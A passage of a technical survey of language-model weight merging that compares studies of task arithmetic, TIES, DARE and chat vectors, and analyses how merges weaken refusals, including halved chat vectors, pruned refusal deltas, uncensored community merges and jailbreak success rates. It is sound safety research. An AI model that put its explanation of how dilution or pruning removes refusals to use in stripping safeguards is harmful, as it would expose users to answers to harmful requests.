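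Merges with those extra steps were more visible on leaderboards. A 7B DARE merge by Yu and colleagues led its size class in January 2024. That model is now mainly of historical interest, and one model's ranking can't show how often a merge beats its sources.

### Merging whatever is available

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on 12 public checkpoints for each of four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The checkpoints varied widely and included models for finance, home automation, theorem proving and Italian. For each model, the researchers drew 15 random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten checkpoints, merged each subset with six methods, and also merged all twelve. They scored the merged models on 16 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

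The table shows the average change in accuracy from the starting model, in points, for five of the methods. Model Stock moves from the starting model towards the average of the checkpoints, and goes further when the deltas point in similar directions. TSV-Merge and Iso-C both use singular value decomposition. TSV-Merge splits each delta into components, keeps the largest, and makes them orthogonal to the components kept from the other deltas. Iso-C splits the summed delta and gives all its components the same size.

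| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic merges of six or more models always beat the starting model, usually by less than a point. A single checkpoint beat it only a quarter of the time. Hitit and colleagues conclude that, of the six methods, only task arithmetic reliably improves on both the starting model and every source model.

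Large merges do beat the starting model, but the claim that they beat their best source doesn't hold up. On Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of four or more models did so. On the other three models, the scores used for the best source seem too low. For Qwen3 4B, the paper uses a score of 54.5, but its own table shows 9 of the 12 checkpoints scoring above the supposed best one, and a quarter of the checkpoints beating the starting model's 55.3. The best source must therefore score above 55.3. The merge of all twelve leads the starting model by 0.88 points, so its lead over the best source is less than 0.88, not the reported 1.72. The other three models have the same problem to a lesser degree.

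The settings also explain much of the ranking. The researchers left mergekit's normalize switch on, so their task arithmetic averages the deltas, and a merge of twelve scales each one to a twelfth of its strength. The measured cosines were close to zero, and the average of n orthogonal deltas of equal length is 1/√n as long as each one, or 29% for twelve. Accuracy stayed flat for overall coefficients from 0.1 to 1.9 but fell sharply at 10, which adds each of the twelve deltas at 0.83 strength. With normalize off, accuracy fell quickly even within the ordinary range. The result therefore supports averaging many deltas, not adding them at full strength as in the original chat vector formula.

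TIES ran with a coefficient of 0.1 and kept only 10% of each delta's entries, which leaves a model very close to its starting point. Hitit and colleagues chose 0.1, the lowest value they tried, because TIES got steadily worse as its coefficient rose when they tuned the methods on merges of all twelve checkpoints. Accuracy was also good when TIES kept nearly all the entries, but they ruled that setting out because TIES then behaves almost like task arithmetic. TIES did little for these checkpoints in the comparison, but it could hardly have had much effect at such a low coefficient.

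The ranking is different when only two models are merged, the case closest to a typical chat vector merge. Task arithmetic beat the starting model in 49% of merges and TIES in 78%, but neither method's average gain is large enough to matter.

A more basic problem for chat vectors is that the Llama checkpoints all descend from Meta's Instruct models, so every Llama merge starts with the whole chat vector already included. The tests also used no chat template, so they didn't measure how the merged models converse or follow instructions. Each pool of twelve includes at least one model whose developer had edited it to stop refusing requests, and none of the 16 benchmarks would detect a loss of refusals.

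A smaller experiment suggests that random selection makes merging harder. The researchers took three mathematics models and three medical models for each Qwen3 size. With task arithmetic and TIES, merging all six models worked about as well in each field as merging only the three from that field.

### Coefficient search against a little training

All the methods that tune coefficients can only produce the base model plus a weighted sum of the deltas. With four deltas, the search covers only a four-dimensional slice of a space with billions of dimensions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, call this an implicit regularization, since it limits how closely a merge can fit the data used to tune it. In October 2026 they examined whether this limit helps by comparing coefficient search with training the merged model's weights on the same tuning data.

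The language experiments used three small Qwen3 base models and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each fine-tuned separately on four tasks: medical diagnosis, sorting bank customers' questions, instruction following as measured by IFEval, and judging how useful an answer is. The tuning data totaled only 361 examples across the four tasks. The scores below are averages over the tasks.

| Model | TIES, searched | Task arithmetic, one shared coefficient | Task arithmetic, best coefficients found | Task arithmetic, then training | Training without merging |
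|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.1 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9 | 73.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 53.1 |

Training after task arithmetic beat the best coefficients on three of the four models. The coefficients had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues tried several kinds of search and reported whichever did best on the test. Training after task arithmetic also beat training the original model on the same 361 examples by 9 to 28 points, so the merge is a valuable starting point.

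A developer with a few hundred good examples in the new language should probably train on them after adding a chat vector. Both SEA-LION models and rinna's 8B model followed this order, with preference training after a merge. However, training can overfit when data are very scarce. In an experiment with two image tasks and only a few examples per class, coefficient search did better than training until more data were available.

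Training on four tasks might also damage other abilities, so the researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and the Python test MBPP, which none of the experts had trained for. Merging alone sometimes did more damage than merging followed by training. Task arithmetic with a searched coefficient cut the 1.7B model's MBPP score from about 50.7 in the original model to 21.7, and training brought it back to 50.0. On the 0.6B model, training raised the average GSM8K score over four merge methods from 40.7 to 50.6 but lowered the MBPP score from 30.7 to 25.7.

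TIES scored 12 to 18 points below task arithmetic on all four language models but 1 to 5 points above it on three image models, so image-classifier results poorly predict language-model results here. DARE, with half the entries dropped, stayed within 1.4 points of task arithmetic on every language model, as expected if random dropping adds only modest noise to a sum.

The TIES runs kept 20% of each delta, and on Qwen3-1.7B the best coefficient found was 1, the highest value in the search range. A wider search raised the score to 63.8, still almost 17 points below task arithmetic's best. The Qwen3 experts started from a base model that couldn't answer in a chat format, so they had to learn to do so, and their deltas may tolerate less trimming than those of experts that start from a chat model. The researchers didn't vary the density, so this explanation is untested.

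### Larger models and specialized experts

In their 2024 study of merging at scale, Yadav and colleagues used Google's PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each size on eight kinds of task, such as summarizing and answering questions, once from the base model and once from an instruction-tuned version. They then merged two to eight of the resulting experts at a time with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE-TIES, for 384 merges in all.

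The choice of starting model mattered much more than the method. When the experts were made from the 8B base model, a merge of two kept 66% of their performance and a merge of eight kept 39%. When they were made from the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 91% and 86%. Larger models were also easier to merge. At 64B with instruction tuning, all four methods, including plain averaging, did about equally well.

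The researchers suggest that large models have so many spare weights that conflicts between experts hardly matter. Another likely reason is that an instruction-tuned model can already do most of these tasks fairly well, so the experts' deltas add less that merging could lose. On kinds of task that none of the experts had trained for, merges of more than six instruction-tuned experts at 24 or 64 billion parameters beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task.

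In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested merging on open models and a harder set of skills. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. For each method that needs tuning, they chose coefficients and densities on separate validation tasks. A merged model's score is the share of each fine-tuned expert's performance that it keeps, averaged across the experts.

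Two versions of Localize-and-Stitch ranked highest. One learns from 1,000 training examples which small part of each delta to keep. The other needs no training data and keeps the largest entries, as TIES does when trimming. Task arithmetic, TIES and Consensus TA ranked in the middle and did much better with instruction-tuned starting models. DARE tended to rank lower, especially on the larger models, which He and colleagues attribute to its randomness.

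A method that trims by size ranked above TIES, so trimming alone can't explain TIES's middling result. Sign election may have hurt it, as in some of the Wizard merges, though the two methods also differ in other ways. He and colleagues also found that training one model on all the skills still gives better results on those skills than merging does when the skills don't conflict and the data are balanced. They also cite a failed merge of Code Llama with Llama 2-chat, both of which descend from Llama 2. Heavy continued pretraining probably made this merge difficult too.

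### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Starting models | What the score rewards | TIES compared with task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitit and colleagues | 3B to 8B models, the Llama ones already chat models | general ability above the starting model's | slightly better with two models, worse with four or more |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B, mostly base models | ability on the experts' own tasks | 12 to 18 points worse |
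| Yadav and colleagues | 1B to 64B, both kinds | keeping the experts' abilities | about equal at 64B with instruction tuning |
| He and colleagues | 2B to 9B, both kinds | keeping the experts' abilities | both in the middle |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. A method that hardly changes the starting model looks safe in tests of general ability and poor in tests of what the experts learned. TSV-Merge lowered general ability in every group of merges that Hitit and colleagues tried. But on the tasks that Yang and colleagues' experts had learned, it beat task arithmetic or came within 0.2 points of it when both used one shared coefficient.

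The same reversal appears within a single experiment. On Qwen3-0.6B, TSV-Merge had the best score on the experts' tasks (69.4) and the worst on GSM8K (30.3), while TIES had the worst on the experts' tasks (50.1) and the best on GSM8K (58.3). On the 1.7B model, however, TIES was worst on both. A chat vector merge has to do well on both kinds of test because it should gain the chat model's behaviour without losing the new language.

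Studies also use the name "task arithmetic" for different operations. One averages up to twelve deltas, while the others sum deltas with a tuned coefficient. The studies also differ in how much tuning they do, which can matter more than the method. On Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the one shared coefficient with separately searched ones raised task arithmetic's score from 73.7 to 80.5, while choosing between task arithmetic and DARE changed the score by only 1.4 points.

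## Refusals and other alignment behaviour in merged open-weight models

Most of the tests behind these rankings measure knowledge, mathematics, code or instruction following. A merged model can do well on all of them and still answer harmful requests that the original chat model would have refused.

A refusal usually begins differently from a helpful answer, so the choice between them can depend on how the model scores two possible first words. For some harmful request, let s be the amount by which the base model favours the helpful opening. Let r be the amount by which the full chat vector shifts that preference towards refusal, and d the shift from all the other deltas in the merge. If these effects are roughly linear and the model always picks the most probable word, it refuses when

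c·r + d > s

where c is the coefficient on the chat vector. A merge can weaken refusals by lowering c. Pruning and sign election can lower r, because they delete parts of the chat vector. Another delta can make d negative if its training taught the model to answer where it should refuse. Researchers have tested a lower c directly on chat vectors. They have tested the effect of other deltas only in part, and the effect of pruning only on a different kind of refusal training.

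### Unsafe answers at full and half strength

Huang and colleagues tested safety with 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven areas, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were safe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in the three worst areas and across all 1,400 prompts.

| Model | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | All seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA + full chat vector | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
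| Chinese-LLaMA + half chat vector | 47.5 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned + full chat vector | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned + half chat vector | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Traditional Chinese model + full chat vector | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Traditional Chinese model, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
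| Traditional Chinese model, fine-tuned + full chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Without Chinese fine-tuning, halving the chat vector raised the number of unsafe answers from 10 to 227. The inequality may explain why the increase was so large. If d is small, the full vector produces a refusal whenever r is greater than s, but half the vector does so only when r is greater than 2s. With half the vector, the model therefore answers the prompts it previously refused for which r is between s and 2s.

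When the fine-tuning delta was also added, halving the chat vector didn't make the model less safe. This doesn't show that half a chat vector is enough for refusals, because the fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA gave only 24 unsafe answers without a chat vector, which left little to improve. The Traditional Chinese model would have been a harder test, because its fine-tuned version gave unsafe answers to 66% of the insult prompts, but Huang and colleagues didn't try half a vector on it.

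The switch to English described earlier also confounds the comparison without fine-tuning. At full strength, only about a fifth of the answers were in Chinese, so the model may have refused mainly because it was answering in English, the language of Meta's safety training.

The counts limit how much this can explain. Even if all 10 unsafe answers at full strength were in Chinese, they would be about 3% of the Chinese answers, compared with 16% at half strength. But the two groups may not be comparable, because the model may have stayed in Chinese mainly on the less harmful prompts. The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model avoids this problem because it answered almost entirely in Chinese with or without the chat vector. Adding the full vector cut its unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4%. This is good evidence that a chat vector can transfer safe behaviour to another language, but it doesn't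 show how quickly that behaviour disappears at lower coefficients.

The unsafe rate is also an imperfect measure of missing refusals. An irrelevant reply may count as safe, and a reply that merely continues an insulting prompt may count as unsafe. The half-strength model followed instructions poorly, so some of its unsafe answers may have merely continued the prompt. Huang and colleagues don't report an unsafe rate for Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning or a chat vector, so it isn't clear how much safety the half-strength vector added.

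Adding the chat vector after training preserved more safety than starting from the chat model. Llama 2-chat gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time after continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese and fine-tuning, more than twice the rate of the fine-tuned model with the chat vector. When the models were given translated toxic text to continue, the average toxicity of their continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 for the continued-pretrained model, 0.11 when the same training started from Llama 2-chat, and 0.07 for the continued-pretrained model with the chat vector.

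### Moving a chat model back towards its base

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) ran a finer test of the coefficient in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They mixed instruction-tuned models with the base models they were tuned from, in steps of 0.1, mainly using SLERP. Their coefficient λ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the instruction-tuned model, so each mixture is nearly the same as the base model plus λ times the chat vector. They did not add a language or skill delta.

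Their main interest was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's N answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. An ECE of 0.5 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 50 percentage points on average. Instruction tuning raised the ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.02 to 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, with little change in accuracy. The instruction-tuned models had become far too confident.

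The safety tests were ToxiGen, on hateful statements, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen, while a lower one is safer on WMDP. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
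| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Scaling the chat vector to 0.9 raises accuracy, improves calibration, and lowers instruction following by less than a point, but it also lowers ToxiGen from 86.4 to 58.2, about two-thirds of the way to the base model's score. A developer who chose the coefficient by IFEval would miss this drop. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same scaling lowers ToxiGen from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

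The fall in ToxiGen scores may reflect worse judgments about hateful statements rather than more hateful output. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic generation, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, whose standard ToxiGen task asks the model to judge whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's scores fit that task because they stay at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model up to λ = 0.5, as they would if the model gave the same answer to nearly every question.

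WMDP tests whether a model knows the answers to dangerous questions, so it doesn't measure refusals either. The scores changed little, and most mixtures scored slightly above both parents, as they did on MMLU-Pro. The sweep is good evidence that behaviours from chat training weaken at different rates as the coefficient falls, but it doesn't show where refusals of harmful requests start to fail.

Raising the coefficient λ above 1 is not a promising way to strengthen refusals. Hu and colleagues found that the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2, and that accuracy and calibration also got worse.

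### Does the base model set a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor" for merges between it and its chat model. Since anyone can already download the base model, they consider such a merge inherently at least as safe and say it adds no new risk.

The argument is partly convincing for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a model that doesn't refuse has easier options than diluting a chat vector. But a base model is harder to use. Gemma's base model scored 19.4% on IFEval and 16.3% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while the mixture at λ = 0.9 scored 76.2% and 55.1%. If that mixture had also lost many of the chat model's refusals, it would combine a chat model's usefulness with a base model's weak safeguards, which neither parent does.

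A mixture's safety need not lie between that of its parents. The experiment's main finding is that many mixtures are more accurate than both parents, and some safety scores also fall outside the parents' range. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower than their base model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than their base model on WMDP. These differences are small and may not matter in practice, but they contradict the claim that no mixture was less safe than its base model.

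For someone who downloads a merged chat model and expects it to refuse as the original did, the relevant loss is the drop from the original chat model, not the comparison with the floor. Hu and colleagues themselves warn that merging can dilute safeguards, and they recommend thorough safety testing before use. Their argument doesn't cover merges with a language or skill delta, which could push the model in directions that neither the base model nor the chat model has moved.

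### Pruned and outvoted refusals

TIES and DARE could weaken refusals even when the chat vector's coefficient is 1. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of refusals under these methods in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into complying with a harmful request) and another to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. They then merged the two at equal weights.

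In the first experiment, the refusal model trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on 9,000. In the second, both trained on 9,000. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks each model refused and the percentage of harmless prompts it did not refuse.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused, 262,000 examples | Jailbreaks refused, 9,000 examples | Harmless prompts not refused, 262,000 examples | Harmless prompts not refused, 9,000 examples |
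|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 28.7 | 28.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Refusal model | 88.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
| Grading model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| SLERP | 81.2 | 58.8 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 | 74.3 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 | 72.9 | 92.4 |

In the first experiment, refusals survived every method. The refusal delta was four to five times as long as the grading delta in every layer, and it determined the sign in 73.5% of the conflicts. Grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to about 13% with the plain average and below 1% with TIES and DARE-TIES. The two deltas were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.011), so opposing directions do not explain the loss.

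The grading model was trained without refusals and refused almost nothing, because it had learned to output a grade instead. It didn't comply with the requests either, so its low refusal rate doesn't make it dangerous in the usual sense. Averaging it with the refusal model lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points when the refusal delta was much longer, but by 18 points in the second experiment.

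Such training doesn't always weaken refusals. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Traditional Chinese without preference training. On its own, that model still gave many unsafe answers, but adding its delta to the model with the chat vector lowered the unsafe rate from 6.1% to 3.4%. However, earlier work cited by Choudhary and colleagues found that merging safe models with one deliberately made unsafe can compromise the merged model.

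DARE-TIES kept the most refusals in the first experiment and the fewest in the second, where the merged model behaved almost exactly like the starting chat model on both sets of prompts. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that random dropping removed enough of the smaller refusal delta for the grading ability to recover. That explanation is incomplete, because DARE's rescaling should make up for the dropped entries, and the grading accuracy of 20.0% was still below the 25% expected from guessing. Repeating the merge with several random draws would show whether DARE-TIES reliably loses these refusals or did so here by chance.

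They also checked which attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) each model needed. In the first DARE-TIES merge, only 5 of the 17 heads needed by the refusal model alone were still necessary, but the merged model refused 85.3% of jailbreaks. In every merge, at least 49% of the heads needed for grading remained necessary, but the merged models had nearly lost the ability to grade. Checking which parts of a delta survive is therefore a poor substitute for testing the merged model's behaviour.

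This experiment covers one pair of fine-tuned versions of a 1B model that already contained the chat vector. In a merge with a language delta, the chat vector would probably be the smaller delta and would lose most sign conflicts, as the grading delta did here, so it's reasonable to expect DARE-TIES or TIES to weaken refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this. However, a refusal may survive more damage than a four-level grade, since it needs a less precise answer.

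### Safety scores hidden in averages

MergeBench, by He and colleagues, should make it possible to compare refusals across more methods, since safety is one of the five skills it covers. Three of its safety tests, with more than 17,000 prompts in total, measure how often a model refuses harmful or adversarial requests. A fourth, XSTest, uses 450 prompts to test for exaggerated refusals, such as rejecting a harmless question because it contains a dangerous-sounding word.

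The published results for each merging method are averages over all five skills, so they don't show which method preserved refusals best. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, task arithmetic kept an average of 90.0% of the experts' performance, TIES 93.7% and DARE 88.8%. A 90% average could come from keeping 90% of every skill, or from keeping four skills completely and losing half of the safety expert's performance.

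Even with separate scores, the benchmark might also overstate how well refusals survive merging. He and colleagues trained the safety experts on about 348,000 examples, compared with 30,000 for instruction following and 6,000 for multilingual understanding. If more training produced longer deltas, as in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the safety deltas would be relatively hard to outvote. He and colleagues also included safety prompts in the validation tasks they used to choose coefficients and densities, which many people who merge models don't do.

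### Community merges on Hugging Face

Community developers publish far more merges than researchers have tested. Large safety studies of Hugging Face models have looked mainly at those whose names or descriptions suggest that someone deliberately reduced their safeguards.

The largest count of uncensored models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for keywords and known accounts, then used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 repositories they found. GPT-5 labelled 12,360 as linked to the removal of safeguards. Most of these were compressed copies of other models, and only 547 (4.4%) were merges, usually of Llama or Mistral models.

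That figure doesn't measure how many merges have weak refusals. A developer who merges a chat model with a medical model and accidentally loses some refusals has no reason to use any of the search terms. Some of the 547 may also not be unsafe, because 10a Labs didn't test whether the models refuse requests and no human checked GPT-5's classifications.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested some models and ran a keyword search up to September 2025, which found 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million recorded downloads. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one person may download the same model many times, and Hugging Face had no count for 837 of the repositories. It is even harder to measure what people do with these models, because they run on users' own computers,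 where developers can't monitor them, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts (the attack success rate) and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched a human's 99.7% of the time.

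The model with the highest attack success rate, 80.0%, was a merge. One of its source models was also tested and refused more often, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that merging can make such models less safe. This is weak evidence because it compares one merge with only one of its sources. Another source may have been just as compliant as the merge, in which case merging only passed on existing behaviour. The models were also found by searching for reduced safeguards, so the 80.0% rate can't be generalised to an ordinary merge of a chat model with a language or mathematics model.

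Nobody appears to have measured refusals systematically in ordinary community merges. The closest work is Hitit and colleagues' evaluation of merged public checkpoints, but their benchmarks didn't cover refusals. A useful study would test each merge and its source models on the same harmful and harmless prompts. Without results for the source models, it would be impossible to tell whether merging removed the refusals or the source models already lacked them.

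Model cards don't fill this gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 75.2% included specific safety information, often buried in a general description. A card can include such information even if the developer didn't test refusals.

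Community merges are probably less well documented than these popular models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. In a broader survey of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), developers disclosed the training data for only 14% and reported anything about bias for 18%. Missing information is a particular problem for merges, because a developer who doesn't know how a source model was trained can't know whether its delta will weaken the chat vector's refusals. Models derived from other derived models are a significant part of the platform. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps removed from an original.

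## Merging methods designed to preserve safety

Developers can protect refusals, which require c·r + d > s, by keeping the chat vector's coefficient c high, preserving the parts of the chat vector that produce r, or shrinking a skill delta that makes d negative. They can also keep an ordinary merging method and include refusals in the score that an automated search uses to choose coefficients.

### Adding safety to the search score

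In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied merges with one poorly aligned source model. They found that merging passes on a model's tendency to answer harmful requests along with its expertise, so one bad source can make the merged model less safe even when the other sources are safe. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks against merged models, later studies also found that merging can sharply increase harmful answers in the worst cases.

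Their remedy works with any merging method that tunes its coefficients on data. They generate synthetic examples for safety and for each expert's field, then add both to the tuning data so that the search optimises alignment along with the experts' skills. The merged models were better aligned and kept their expertise.

The protection depends on how much safety counts in the score. Suppose a program maximises w·A + (1 − w)·R, where A is accuracy on a skill and R is the share of harmful prompts refused. A change that adds 2 points of accuracy and removes 10 points of refusals raises the score whenever w is above 0.83. The search can also overfit to the harmful prompts. A model can get a high R by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, so the score also needs to measure how often the model answers harmless prompts.

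### A full-strength chat vector for medical and financial models

Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose a method called MergeAlign. It takes a base model, a version trained for some field and the official chat model, and computes

θ_new = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_chat

This is Huang and colleagues' chat vector formula with a domain delta in place of the language delta. It needs no data, and a merge takes three or four minutes on one graphics card.

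The main experiments used public medical and financial models built on Llama 3 8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. For comparison, the researchers trained the domain models on 7,000 preference examples, using either DPO or ORPO. The table gives average scores on each field's tests and the percentage of safe answers to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies.

| Model | Medical tests | Safe answers, medical | Financial tests | Safe answers, financial |
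|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base model) | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Domain model | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Domain model + DPO | 59.5 | 39.6 | 70.4 | 35.1 |
| Domain model + ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign was almost as safe as the chat model and lost less than half a point on either field's tests. Both merges gave safe answers to 99.7% of 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, although that test is lenient enough for the untrained base model to score 70.9%.

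The domain scores are less impressive than they look, because the medical model led the general chat model by only 3.3 points to begin with. Large gains and losses on individual tasks also partly cancel out in the averages. The financial merge gained 8.8 points on judging the sentiment of financial news but lost 6.8 on answering conversational questions about company reports.

The comparison with preference training is uneven. MergeAlign reuses all of Meta's safety training, while the DPO and ORPO models were trained on 7,000 examples using small adapters. Training all the medical model's weights with ORPO raised its BeaverTails score from 81.5 to 89.6, and switching to a dataset with more informative responses instead raised it to 86.1. The experiment shows that a good chat vector beats a small amount of preference training, but not that merging beats training in general.

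It's also surprising that a plain sum works so well here, since task arithmetic with Sailor and Qwen1.5-Chat lost so much. The relative sizes of the deltas may explain the difference. Thakkar and colleagues found that the merged models were about equally far from the domain model and the chat model. The merge differs from the domain model by exactly τ_chat and from the chat model by exactly τ_domain, so the two deltas must be about the same length, whereas Sailor's language delta was more than ten times as large as the chat vector.

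Coefficients below 1 gave worse results, and the researchers didn't try any above 1. The SLERP merges also became less safe as the chat model's share decreased. The medical merge's safety score fell from 88.5 at a 70% share to 79.4 at 30%.

MergeAlign failed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where adding the chat vector made the model both worse at mathematics and less safe. The same procedure made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B safer with little loss of coding ability. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. A mismatch in the sizes of the deltas could also be responsible, but they don't report those sizes for the Qwen models. Dropping half of the entries with DARE improved both the mathematics and safety scores, but not enough to make the merge successful.

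### Weakening the skill delta instead

If skill training starts from a chat model, the chat vector is already there at full strength, and the threat to refusals comes from the skill delta. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes merging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. With a share a of the fine-tuned model, a simple weighted average is

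(1 − a)·θ_chat + a·(θ_chat + δ) = θ_chat + a·δ

so the merge keeps c at 1 and multiplies d by a. Suppose that for some harmful request r is 3, s is 2 and fine-tuning makes d equal to −1.5. The fine-tuned model complies, because 3 − 1.5 is less than 2. At a = 0.5, the left side is 2.25 and the refusal returns.

If fine-tuning ended at the minimum of a roughly quadratic loss, half of the delta keeps three quarters of the improvement in that loss. The paper reports that such merges reduce the decline in safety and even improve performance on the new task. They need no safety data, which helps because developers seldom release the data used to train a chat model to refuse.

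SafeMERGE, which Song and Zheng discuss, merges only selected layers with an aligned model. This could preserve more of the skill if the damage to refusals is concentrated in a few layers. Neither approach helps a developer whose continued-pretrained model never had a chat vector.

### LED-Merging

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to spare the particular weights that refusals depend on. Their method needs the base model, the fine-tuned models and a set of questions with answers for each task, including safety. It has three steps:

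1. Location scores every weight θ by the average of |θ·∂L/∂θ| over a task's examples, where L is the loss on the answer. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The program computes the score in both the base model and the fine-tuned one.
2. Election keeps the weights that rank in the top share r in both models.
3. The disjoint step removes any weight that two or more tasks have elected.

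The merge then multiplies each delta by a coefficient and adds it only at that delta's remaining weights. If the chat model and the code model both elect the same weight, LED-Merging discards both changes and keeps the base value, even if the changes have the same sign, whereas TIES would keep at least one of them.

A weakness of the importance score is that it multiplies the gradient by the weight itself, not by the change fine-tuning made to the weight. A weight can be important in both models even if chat training barely changed it, so the elected weights aren't necessarily the ones whose changes produce refusals.

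The Llama 3 experiments merged the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mathematics model, a code model or both. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 21.50% for the chat model, 42.00% for the mathematics model and 61.25% for the code model. Each table cell gives a merge's attack success rate, then its score on the skill tests.

| Method | Chat + code (MBPP) | Chat + mathematics (GSM8K) | All three (GSM8K, MBPP) |
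|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 38.00; 37.8 | 26.50; 54.59 | 32.00; 13.12, 21.8 |
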